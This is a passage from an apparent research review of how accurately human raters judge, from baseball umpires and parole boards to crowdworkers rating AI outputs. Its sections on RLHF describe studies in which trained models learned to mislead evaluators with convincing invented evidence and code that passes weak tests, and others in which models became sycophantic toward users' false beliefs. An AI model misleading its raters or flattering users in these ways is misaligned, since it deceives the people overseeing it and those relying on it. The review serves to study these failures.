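Nobody can observe an umpire's attention directly, so Archsmith and colleagues inferred it from accuracy. If umpires get more calls right when more depends on them, they are probably concentrating harder. The economists measured how much depends on a call by its leverage, ignoring the sign of the difference:

leverage = chance the home team wins after a strike call − chance it wins after a ball call

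A call's leverage is how much it changes a team's chance of winning, estimated by simulating five million games. Half of calls have a leverage below about 0.01, or one percentage point, and only one in a hundred exceeds 0.08. NBER's *Among Umpires, Calls Improve When the Stakes Are High* (2021) gives an example of a pitch with leverage that high. The batting team is three runs behind in the last inning, with runners on all three bases and nobody out, and the batter has two strikes and no balls.

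Their model predicts the chance of a correct call from the leverage of that call, the total leverage of earlier pitches in the half-inning (one team's turn to bat) and the expected leverage of its remaining pitches. A fixed effect for each game removes differences between umpires, ballparks and days.

When the leverage of a call was one standard deviation higher, umpires were 0.61 percentage points more likely to get it right. That is less than one extra correct call a game, but it would lift an average umpire above nearly three-quarters of his colleagues. A similar increase in the leverage of earlier pitches lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points, and an increase in the leverage expected later lowered it by 0.49 points. The economists concluded that umpires have limited attention, that demanding calls use it up, and that umpires save some of it when they expect important calls later.

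Umpires get a break of about two minutes between half-innings. High stakes before the break had no detectable effect on accuracy after it, and the 95% range rules out a carry-over of more than about an eighth of the effect within a half-inning. Umpires also did not get steadily worse as the game went on. Their accuracy in the third to eighth innings stayed within about 0.1 points of its level in the second, then fell by 0.39 points in the ninth. These figures come from the 2021 working paper. Archsmith and colleagues reached the same conclusions about stakes and breaks in the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2025.

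The weak point is inferring attention from accuracy, which works only if important pitches are as hard to call as unimportant ones. In its checks, the working paper controls for a pitch's speed, spin and movement, but not for how close it came to the edge of the strike zone, and it deliberately leaves out the count. In Molyneux's figures, umpires got about 94% of calls right with no balls and two strikes, and 86% on the first pitch. Their sensitivity was the same, but batters with two strikes leave them easier calls. Calls with two strikes also tend to have high leverage, because another strike ends the batter's turn. Some of the 0.61 points may therefore reflect easier pitches.

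The same problem could affect the estimate for future stakes. With two outs and two strikes, the half-inning will probably end soon, so little leverage remains, and the pitch is likely to be easy to call. Umpires would then seem to pay less attention when more leverage remained, even if their attention never changed. Fitting the umpire's curve separately for high and low stakes would be a better test, since a loss of attention should make the curve shallower.

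Heat has a similarly small effect. *The impact of temperature on labor quality* (Fesselmeyer, 2021) found that umpires' accuracy was just under one percentage point lower in games played above 95°F than in games at 70 to 80°F, and more than one point lower on borderline pitches. Annotators seldom work in such heat, but the result suggests that working conditions can affect even highly trained raters.

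### The influence of the previous verdict

An umpire who has just called a strike is slightly less likely to call the next pitch a strike. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, compared pitches with the same location and count, using about 1.5 million called pitches from 2008 to 2012. The chance of a strike was 0.9 percentage points lower after a called strike than after a called ball, and 1.5 points lower when the two calls were on consecutive pitches, with no swing in between. It was 2.1 points lower after two called strikes in a row than after two called balls in a row.

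Umpires' bias against calling two strikes in a row was ten to fifteen times as large on pitches within an inch and a half of the edge of the strike zone as on obvious ones. Pitchers didn't cause this bias, because they were slightly more likely to throw another true strike after a called strike.

Chen and his co-authors think the gambler's fallacy is the best explanation. People who hold this mistaken belief expect chance events to alternate more than they do, so after a strike they expect a ball. Umpires reversed themselves more after correct calls than after mistakes, which suggests they weren't making up for calls they regretted. Chen and his co-authors couldn't rule out a contrast effect, in which a good pitch makes the next one look worse.

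A formula in their paper converts the lean into the share of decisions that would have gone the other way:

share reversed = 2 × lean × a × (1 − a)

where *a* is the usual share of positive verdicts. Umpires call about 30% of these pitches strikes, so a lean of 1.5 points changes 2 × 0.015 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about six calls in every thousand.

The pattern also appeared in 150,357 decisions by American asylum judges. Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case, and the gap reached 3.3 points in some groups of cases. Courts assign these cases to judges at random, and each judge takes them in the order they were filed. But asylum claims have no reference answer, so we can't tell from the data which decisions were wrong.

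An experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper with loan officers in India had reference answers, because the officers reviewed old applications and the bank knew which borrowers had repaid. Each officer saw six applications in random order. Some officers earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether or not the loan was good. They were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one, and the moderate officers among them, who were neither very strict nor very lenient, were 23 points less likely. Among officers paid for accuracy, the overall effect was too small to detect, though moderate officers were still about 5 points less likely to approve after an approval.

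Most sets of six loans in this experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, a design that auditors should avoid copying. It meant that the next loan was good 60% of the time after a good loan, but 80% of the time after a bad one. An officer who noticed this would have had good reason to alternate between approving and rejecting. Chen and colleagues doubt that officers noticed, because those with the most to gain from accuracy alternated least. But an auditor who puts exactly two flawed answers in every batch could teach raters to stop looking for flaws after the second. Auditors can avoid this by deciding at random, for each item separately, whether it will be flawed.

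If a developer gives every annotator the same items in the same order, the same items will follow an easy approval for everyone. Annotators' judgments of those items will then be biased in the same direction, and voting won't remove the bias. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator turns most of this bias into random error.

### The parole boards

The best-known study of tired decision-makers, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined Israeli parole boards. It found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people took this to mean that hungry judges refuse parole.

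Critics replied that the cases did not come in random order. *The Myth of the Hungry Judge*, an account of the dispute by the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, reports Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's finding that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won parole about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. That difference alone is too small to explain a fall in the parole rate from 65% to almost nothing.

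Glöckner (2016) used simulations in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* to argue that the original study had overestimated the effect. Favourable rulings take longer, so a board that plans its time will avoid starting one just before a break. Suppose ten minutes remain before lunch, and granting parole takes fifteen minutes while refusing it takes five. If the board can guess from the file which kind of case is next, it will start only the likely refusals. The last ruling before lunch will nearly always be a refusal, even if the board decides each case as it would have first thing in the morning.

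Glöckner's argument shows that shuffling the cases isn't enough to isolate the effect of fatigue if the rater can choose when to stop, though hunger or tiredness may still have had an effect. The parole data also can't show whether judges made more mistakes late in a session, because nobody knows which prisoners the boards should have released. Tired judges may have become worse at telling cases apart, or they may have told them apart equally well but raised their threshold for release.

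### Comparing raters with themselves

Annotation platforms have both of these problems, and their annotators can also leave. Imagine 100 annotators, half of whom are right 90% of the time and half 70%, so the group averages 80%. After an hour, 25 of the weaker ones quit. The average rises to 83%, and the group seems to have improved with practice. If everyone who stayed had also lost three percentage points to fatigue, the average would still be about 80%, and an auditor would not detect the fatigue. If the best annotators left first, the auditor would overestimate fatigue.

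Comparing each annotator's later work with their own earlier work solves this. According to the University of Maryland, a study of air pollution similarly compared the same umpires' calls as they traveled to different places, and found that carbon monoxide and fine particles made the calls less accurate.

For AI raters, a simple model is

chance of a correct answer = rater's baseline + item's baseline + β × (time since last break)

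The model's baselines are fixed effects for each rater's skill and each item's difficulty. If each rater gets the items in a different random order, every item will appear early for some raters and late for others, so the model can separate tiredness from difficulty. The auditor should prevent raters from skipping items, or at least record which ones they skip.

The software should also schedule some breaks at random times. People tend to rest when they are already struggling, so comparing breaks they chose themselves could make rest look useless or even harmful. Random breaks would also show whether two minutes is enough, as it seemed to be for umpires.

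One rater's results will usually be too noisy to establish whether accuracy fell during a session. If a rater is right 90% of the time and answers 100 check items in each half, accuracy in the two halves can differ by about 8 percentage points in either direction by chance alone. An auditor needs about 3,800 independent answers from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88% across a whole workforce.

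### Do annotators tire?

In the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The photographs have known answers, and the dataset includes the order in which each worker saw them. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared the two halves of each worker's session. Workers were right 94.9% of the time on average, but the accuracy of 18 of them fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% for a short stretch in the middle and then recovered.

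Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs didn't cause the 18 workers' falls in accuracy. If every worker had the average accuracy, chance would produce only one or two falls this large. Less accurate workers' results vary more, so chance may explain a few more of the 18. Nine of the 18 passed the attention checks, which are easy items that platforms include to catch people who aren't trying. A rater can pass enough of these over a whole session and still do poor work for half of it.

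Mou and colleagues picked out these 18 workers, 0.7% of the total, because their accuracy had fallen so far, so they don't show how much a typical annotator tires. The number of workers who improved by more than ten points would help distinguish fatigue, which should mostly lower accuracy in the second half, from passing lapses, which are equally likely in either half.

In a longer project, described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The students also gave the same label to more tweets in a row. The average run grew from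 about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and it rose consistently for two of the three students. The researchers suspect that those two were labelling without much thought.

Umpires alternate too much, so longer runs would be a different kind of mistake. But runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If tweets come in random order, the average run is

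1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of the labels)

With the final mix of labels, about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, runs of identical labels would average 1.6 labels if the order were random. If a later batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be 1.85, even with perfectly attentive annotators. An auditor should compare each annotator's runs with the average expected from the mix of labels before attributing long runs to fatigue.

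The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. Annotators sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet to under 9, but agreement was related to the time between their labels on the same tweet, not to their speed. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues cite university deadlines, which spread the later work over more days.

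The decline in agreement may have a simpler explanation. All three students labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, so they may have been working side by side. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked. If they did, their early agreement was too high, and some of the later decline could mean that they had started to work independently. The tweets have no reference answers, so nobody can tell whether the students became less accurate.

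### Strain shared by many annotators

Neither data set contains preference labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress could shift such labels in a consistent direction. For example, annotators who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide might come to prefer responses that comfort the user at once over responses that move on to practical help. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not measure the effect.

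Its argument about averaging is simple. Suppose annotators who aren't under strain would choose the comforting response with probability p, and strain raises that by δ. If a share *f* of the labels comes from annotators under strain, then

observed preference = p + f × δ

If p is 50%, a fifth of the labels are affected and the shift is 15 points, the observed preference is 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 50%. This can happen even when annotators work in different buildings and don't influence one another, as long as strain moves their choices in the same direction.

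A separate problem is that annotators who work under the same conditions may give answers that rise and fall together. In the paper's example, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their labels estimate an average only about as precisely as labels from 48 independent people would. The correlation makes any shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

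A move from 50% to 53% raises the comforting response's score in the reward model by about 0.12. Training can amplify this increase. In the idealised case, it multiplies the odds that the finished model gives the comforting response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. These numbers are illustrative, and the real shift could be zero.

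There is very little direct evidence on whether preference annotators tire or drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers sort harmful material, and that evidence from preference ranking is limited. Proof that moderators suffer strain would not show that strain changes which of two chatbot answers a person prefers.

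A developer could test for such a change without knowing which answers are right. It could give the same pairs of responses to randomly chosen annotators early in a session and to others late, then compare how often each group picks the more comforting response. Detecting a rise from 55% to 60% would require about 1,500 independent choices from each group. To test the effect of distressing material, the developer could also randomly vary whether the prompts in the preceding hour are upsetting or neutral, with the annotators' consent and support for anyone who needs it.

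## How often do people judging AI outputs miss errors?

Even well-rested raters make mistakes. Several studies have checked people's judgments of AI outputs against known answers. Some count missed errors (flawed outputs that raters accept) or false alarms (sound outputs that they reject). Others measure how much raters favor certain styles, such as long or confident answers, but this doesn't by itself show how often raters are wrong.

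### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired online crowdworkers to mark errors in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers instructed the models to write some texts authoritatively and others cautiously, and didn't show the crowdworkers these instructions. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and used their own judgments as the reference answers.

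Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for authoritative answers and narrower for cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

These results compare error totals, so they don't give a miss rate. A crowdworker who misses one error and reports another that isn't there still gets the total right. The researchers could also see each answer's tone when they checked it, and they knew what they were testing.

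Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. In a related experiment, the team sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer written for a different question. The crowdworkers rated it below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them would have passed an attention check. But they also reported too many factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though an answer's facts don't depend on the question. Their low opinion of the answers seems to have led them to report errors that weren't there.

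### Answers trained to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people missed errors in a model's outputs before and after it went through RLHF. In one task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge its answer. The reference answer came from three to five people who had no time limit. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The reference was a set of tests, 34 per problem on average. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

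| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted | All mistaken verdicts | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions; a reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs; passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

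The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. In the first row, raters were wrong more often than if they had flipped a coin.

In the programming figures, approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed about the same, nearly all the new mistakes were wrong programs that raters accepted, and raters rejected about as many correct programs as before. Raters who had only become more lenient would have rejected fewer correct programs, so the figures suggest that these raters had become worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

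The raters tried at least as hard on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that raters wrote. In the question task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

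The models were small ones from 2023, and raters had only three minutes to check a claim about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so the percentages are a poor guide to how often raters miss errors today. The comparison between the two versions is more useful because raters worked under the same limits both times.

### Planted bugs

Raters still miss errors when they have more time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code reviews by contractors who also labelled ChatGPT's training data for OpenAI. Other contractors had inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded a description of each bug as the reference answer. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per task. They could run the code and consult manuals.

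AI models that OpenAI used as critics still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and also because they didn't know some software libraries well and some bugs were difficult. But people reported far fewer imaginary or trivial problems than the critics did. Reviewers who started from a critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary problems than the critic did by itself.

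The share of bugs that reviewers catch depends heavily on which bugs are in the test. The team asked the contractors who planted bugs to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. It also used natural bugs that earlier annotators had found in ChatGPT's code. These were easier for people to spot, partly because the set left out any bug the annotators had missed. A catch rate measured on that set would therefore overstate how well reviewers do.

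The team also ran a critic on answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time.

The 24% covers only the "flawless" answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed a mistaken critique. Even so, the gap suggests that a second unaided rater often misses the same errors as the first.

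OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that this early work had dealt with simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer AI code reviewer can run programs and read a whole code repository. It has the same trade-off between catching more bugs and raising more false alarms, though a newer model improved on both.

### Correcting an AI's suggestion

Some raters see an AI's verdict before they give their own. A radiologist who sees an AI's suggestion while reading a scan can accept a wrong suggestion or overrule a right one. A biopsy or later diagnosis may reveal either error, though less often for patients the radiologist clears, as in the pneumonia study.

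In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked data that an AI had extracted from emissions tables. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked an entry as wrong. They missed more of the AI's mistakes than the other annotators did, but changed fewer entries that were already right. Overall, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others.

The extra work seems to have made annotators object less readily, which slightly improved accuracy in this task but could be dangerous in an overseer of an AI agent. Annotators who liked AI less were also more accurate, because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. That result is less certain because more than half of the annotators didn't answer the survey about their attitudes.

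It's hard to tell from these studies how much better experts are than lay raters. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability. Hosking and colleagues served as the experts in their comparison with crowdworkers, but they also supplied the reference answers, so the experts' miss rate was zero by definition. A fair comparison would score both groups against a reference that neither had produced.

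### Length, bold text and vocabulary

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested how well annotators recognise the better of two outputs, using outputs deliberately made to differ in quality. Annotators who compared outputs directly favoured the better one about two-thirds of the time. When annotators scored each output against a detailed list of criteria, the better one came out ahead only 54% of the time, and the task took more than twice as long.

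Studies of style usually have no ground truth to compare ratings with. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users see answers from two unnamed models and pick one. It estimated how much each feature of an answer mattered to the vote, after allowing for the other features and for which model wrote the answer.

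The effects were small. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.0%. The same advantage in bold text would raise it to 52.6%, and in varied vocabulary to 53.9%. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, these effects would correspond to reward differences of about 0.08, 0.10 and 0.16 points.

Even a small preference for style can change a ranking when many models are close together. Adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and one model that used a lot of formatting fell 48 places. But the adjusted ranking didn't match outside tests of ability any better than the original. Bold text, like extra length, may make an answer more useful, so we can't tell from the votes how much of the preference is a mistake.

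These biases don't appear in every dataset. Compar:IA's voters had no detectable preference for the first answer, which won 49.94% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), where annotators compared short pieces of role-play, the second response won 43.6% of comparisons and the first 39.2%. The winner was longer in only 51% of them. The annotators used detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, which may have reduced length bias, but short outputs also leave less room for it. Bold text had a larger effect than length on Compar:IA, but *WorldPM* (2025) reports that length was the main style factor in models trained to predict preferences.

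### Flattery

A sycophantic model agrees with users even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters would reward this. Using 266 common misconceptions, they asked crowdworkers to choose between a response that convincingly endorsed the mistake and one that corrected and explained it. Five people judged each pair without internet access.

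People usually chose the correction over the flattering response, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used in training Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the flattering response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Ordinary flattery would probably be less persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 flattering responses to each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

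The problem looks milder in ordinary preference data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took three large sets of human choices and calculated how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less.

| Data set | All comparisons | User's factual claim is valid | User's moral claim is invalid |
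|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

*Figures are in percentage points.*

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right, and choosing an agreeable answer then isn't an error. The 23.4-point preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. An AI model judged which claims were valid and how much each response agreed with them. Its judgments matched people's in about 92% of test cases, so the smallest differences in the table may not be meaningful.

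Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages, which may make them more receptive to flattery than a stranger would be. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and saw the models that produced them as less biased.

### Why an approval rate isn't an error rate

Software can easily record how often an overseer approves an AI's work. But a high approval rate may mean that the overseer is careless or that the work is good. If a share *s* of the items is flawed and the overseer approves a share *a* of all items, the lowest possible miss rate is

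(a + s − 1) / s

or zero if that is negative. The highest is *a*/*s*, or 100% if that is smaller.

Estimates of *s* for AI-written code vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of samples failed security tests and another that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. Suppose a reviewer approves 88% of the code they see. If 45% of it is flawed, they missed at least 73% of the flawed code. If 12.1% is flawed, they could have missed anywhere from about 1% to all of the flawed code.

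The best recent evidence on people who oversee coding agents measures how closely they review the agents' work, not how often they miss errors. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can miss the harm these actions do, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because they used agents more.

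The developers were describing their own habits, and the survey didn't record whether the actions they approved without careful review were harmful, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because people seldom report careless approvals that did no damage.

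*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that developers who repeatedly approve an agent's actions may do so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and not necessarily because they trust it. Developers who turn on automatic approval may still be watching the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. An auditor who looked only at approvals would miss those interruptions.

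To measure errors, the auditor needs to know which approved and rejected actions were harmful. Carefully checking a random sample of both would give an estimate of missed errors and false alarms.

### How training strengthens a lean

A model can be much more biased than the people who labelled its training data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens with flattery. In their analysis, a user says something false, and each response either agrees or corrects the mistake.

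The measure is the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, averaged over pairs that contain one agreeing and one non-agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score exactly when this average is positive.

A reward model can score correction higher on average even when raters choose agreement more than half the time, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the flattery is blatant. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

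Training then changes the odds that the model agrees with a false claim:

new odds = old odds × (average of e^(score/λ) for agreeing responses) / (average of e^(score/λ) for correcting responses)

As before, λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose raters choose the response that agrees with the user 55% of the time in every pair, which makes agreeing responses worth 0.2 points more. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4. A model that agreed with 20% of false claims would then agree with 65%, while one that started at 1% would reach about 7%. The same bias therefore causes a smaller increase in a model that already corrects users firmly.

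The exponentials give most weight to the highest-scoring responses, so a few very persuasive flattering responses can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average, especially if the penalty is weak.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several new responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of new responses grew, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

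This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimising for a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The experiment supports the second half of the theory, that a gap in scores changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that raters caused the gap, because the team started with finished reward models, which can misjudge facts on their own.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the lean is stronger when people label responses to their own prompts, since they may share the mistaken belief. A developer could test this by having both the prompt writers and other people label the same pairs of responses.

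They also propose lowering the score of any response that agrees with a false claim, by just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. The rest of the reward would stay the same, but the developer would need a reliable way to detect both false claims and agreement with them. If the detector made systematic mistakes, the model could learn to exploit those too.

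## When raters disagree, is anyone wrong?

If two umpires call the same pitch differently, one of them is wrong, because the ball either touched the strike zone or missed it, but two annotators who prefer different chatbot replies may both be right. A developer who counts every minority label as an error will penalise some careful raters, but treating every disagreement as a matter of taste will leave real mistakes in the training data.

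### Four sources of different labels

The simplest source of disagreement is a slip, where the rater misreads a reply, misunderstands the task or clicks the wrong button. One example was the score of 47 for a reply that only echoed the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues found another such reply that got 91 out of 100.

A case or an instruction can also be ambiguous. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. In one response the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed the prompt where a user would type commands. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Instructions to annotators can be just as unclear. If annotators are asked to pick the more helpful response, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally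 supportive.

Sometimes raters understand the case but disagree because their values differ. Another user in the same study asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response was a refusal, and the other was enthusiastic. Raters can agree on what each response did and still disagree about what a chatbot should do.

Finally, a rater may have no settled view. When a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, the chatbot declined to take a side, and one annotator scored that reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced to the annotator the first time and evasive the second. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases, often because the reply was a routine greeting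 or thank-you. In another 14, they thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot. They based these judgments on reading the replies, so the split is partly their own opinion.

### How much disagreement is error?

Zhang and colleagues looked for disagreement in two sets of preference data. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

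The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for instance in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
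| A flaw in a response, such as an invented fact | 14% | 24% |

*A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.*

Xu, Santosh and Plank conclude from this study, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. That reads too much into the last row, which counts mistakes by the AI rather than by annotators. An annotator who missed an invented fact that another noticed made an error, but if both noticed it and one thought it trivial, perhaps neither did. The list also has no entry for wrong clicks or unread responses, so the true share of annotator error could be lower or higher than 25%.

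The annotators never gave their reasons, and almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher who looks for a legitimate reason for the disagreement will usually find one. Three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each data set and agreed only moderately, at just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a related kind of circular reasoning, in which people infer from disagreement that a task is subjective, then cite its subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

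Still, Zhang and colleagues make a good case that much of the disagreement isn't random, and that standard training takes little account of it. The reward models they tested scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed over which was better as when they agreed. An AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's disputed pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. They also built a reward model that predicts how much people's opinions of a response vary. Given one strongly disputed pair and one agreed pair from MultiPref, it would identify the disputed one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

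### Inferring the truth from the labels alone

The classic way to separate good raters from bad ones without a reference answer comes from medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, assume that each case has one true label, which nobody can see, and that each rater has their own error rates. The method estimates both together:

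1. Take the majority's label as a first guess at the truth.
2. Work out each rater's error rates against the current guess.
3. Use those rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each case, which gives accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

With two possible labels, harmful and harmless, the model gives the probability of any set of verdicts on a case as

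P(verdicts) = μ × P(verdicts if harmful) + (1 − μ) × P(verdicts if harmless)

where μ is the share of cases that are harmful. Each of the other two terms is a product with one factor per rater, because the model assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), the method needs at least three raters whose labels carry some information, and the repeated steps don't always reach the best-fitting answer.

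When its assumptions hold, the method can be more accurate than a majority vote. Suppose half of all replies are harmful. One rater flags 90% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones, and two weaker raters each flag 60% of harmful replies and 40% of harmless ones. If only the strong rater flags a reply, the odds that it is harmful are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the method labels it harmful even though most raters didn't flag it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when raters are likely to have different biases.

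It is hard to say whether a rater is wrong when a case has more than one defensible label. Suppose five annotators judge 100 jokes written by a chatbot. All five find 20 of them offensive and 50 harmless. Four annotators also find the other 30 harmless, but the fifth, who belongs to the group those jokes are about, finds them offensive. None of the annotators misread a joke, and all of them would give the same labels again.

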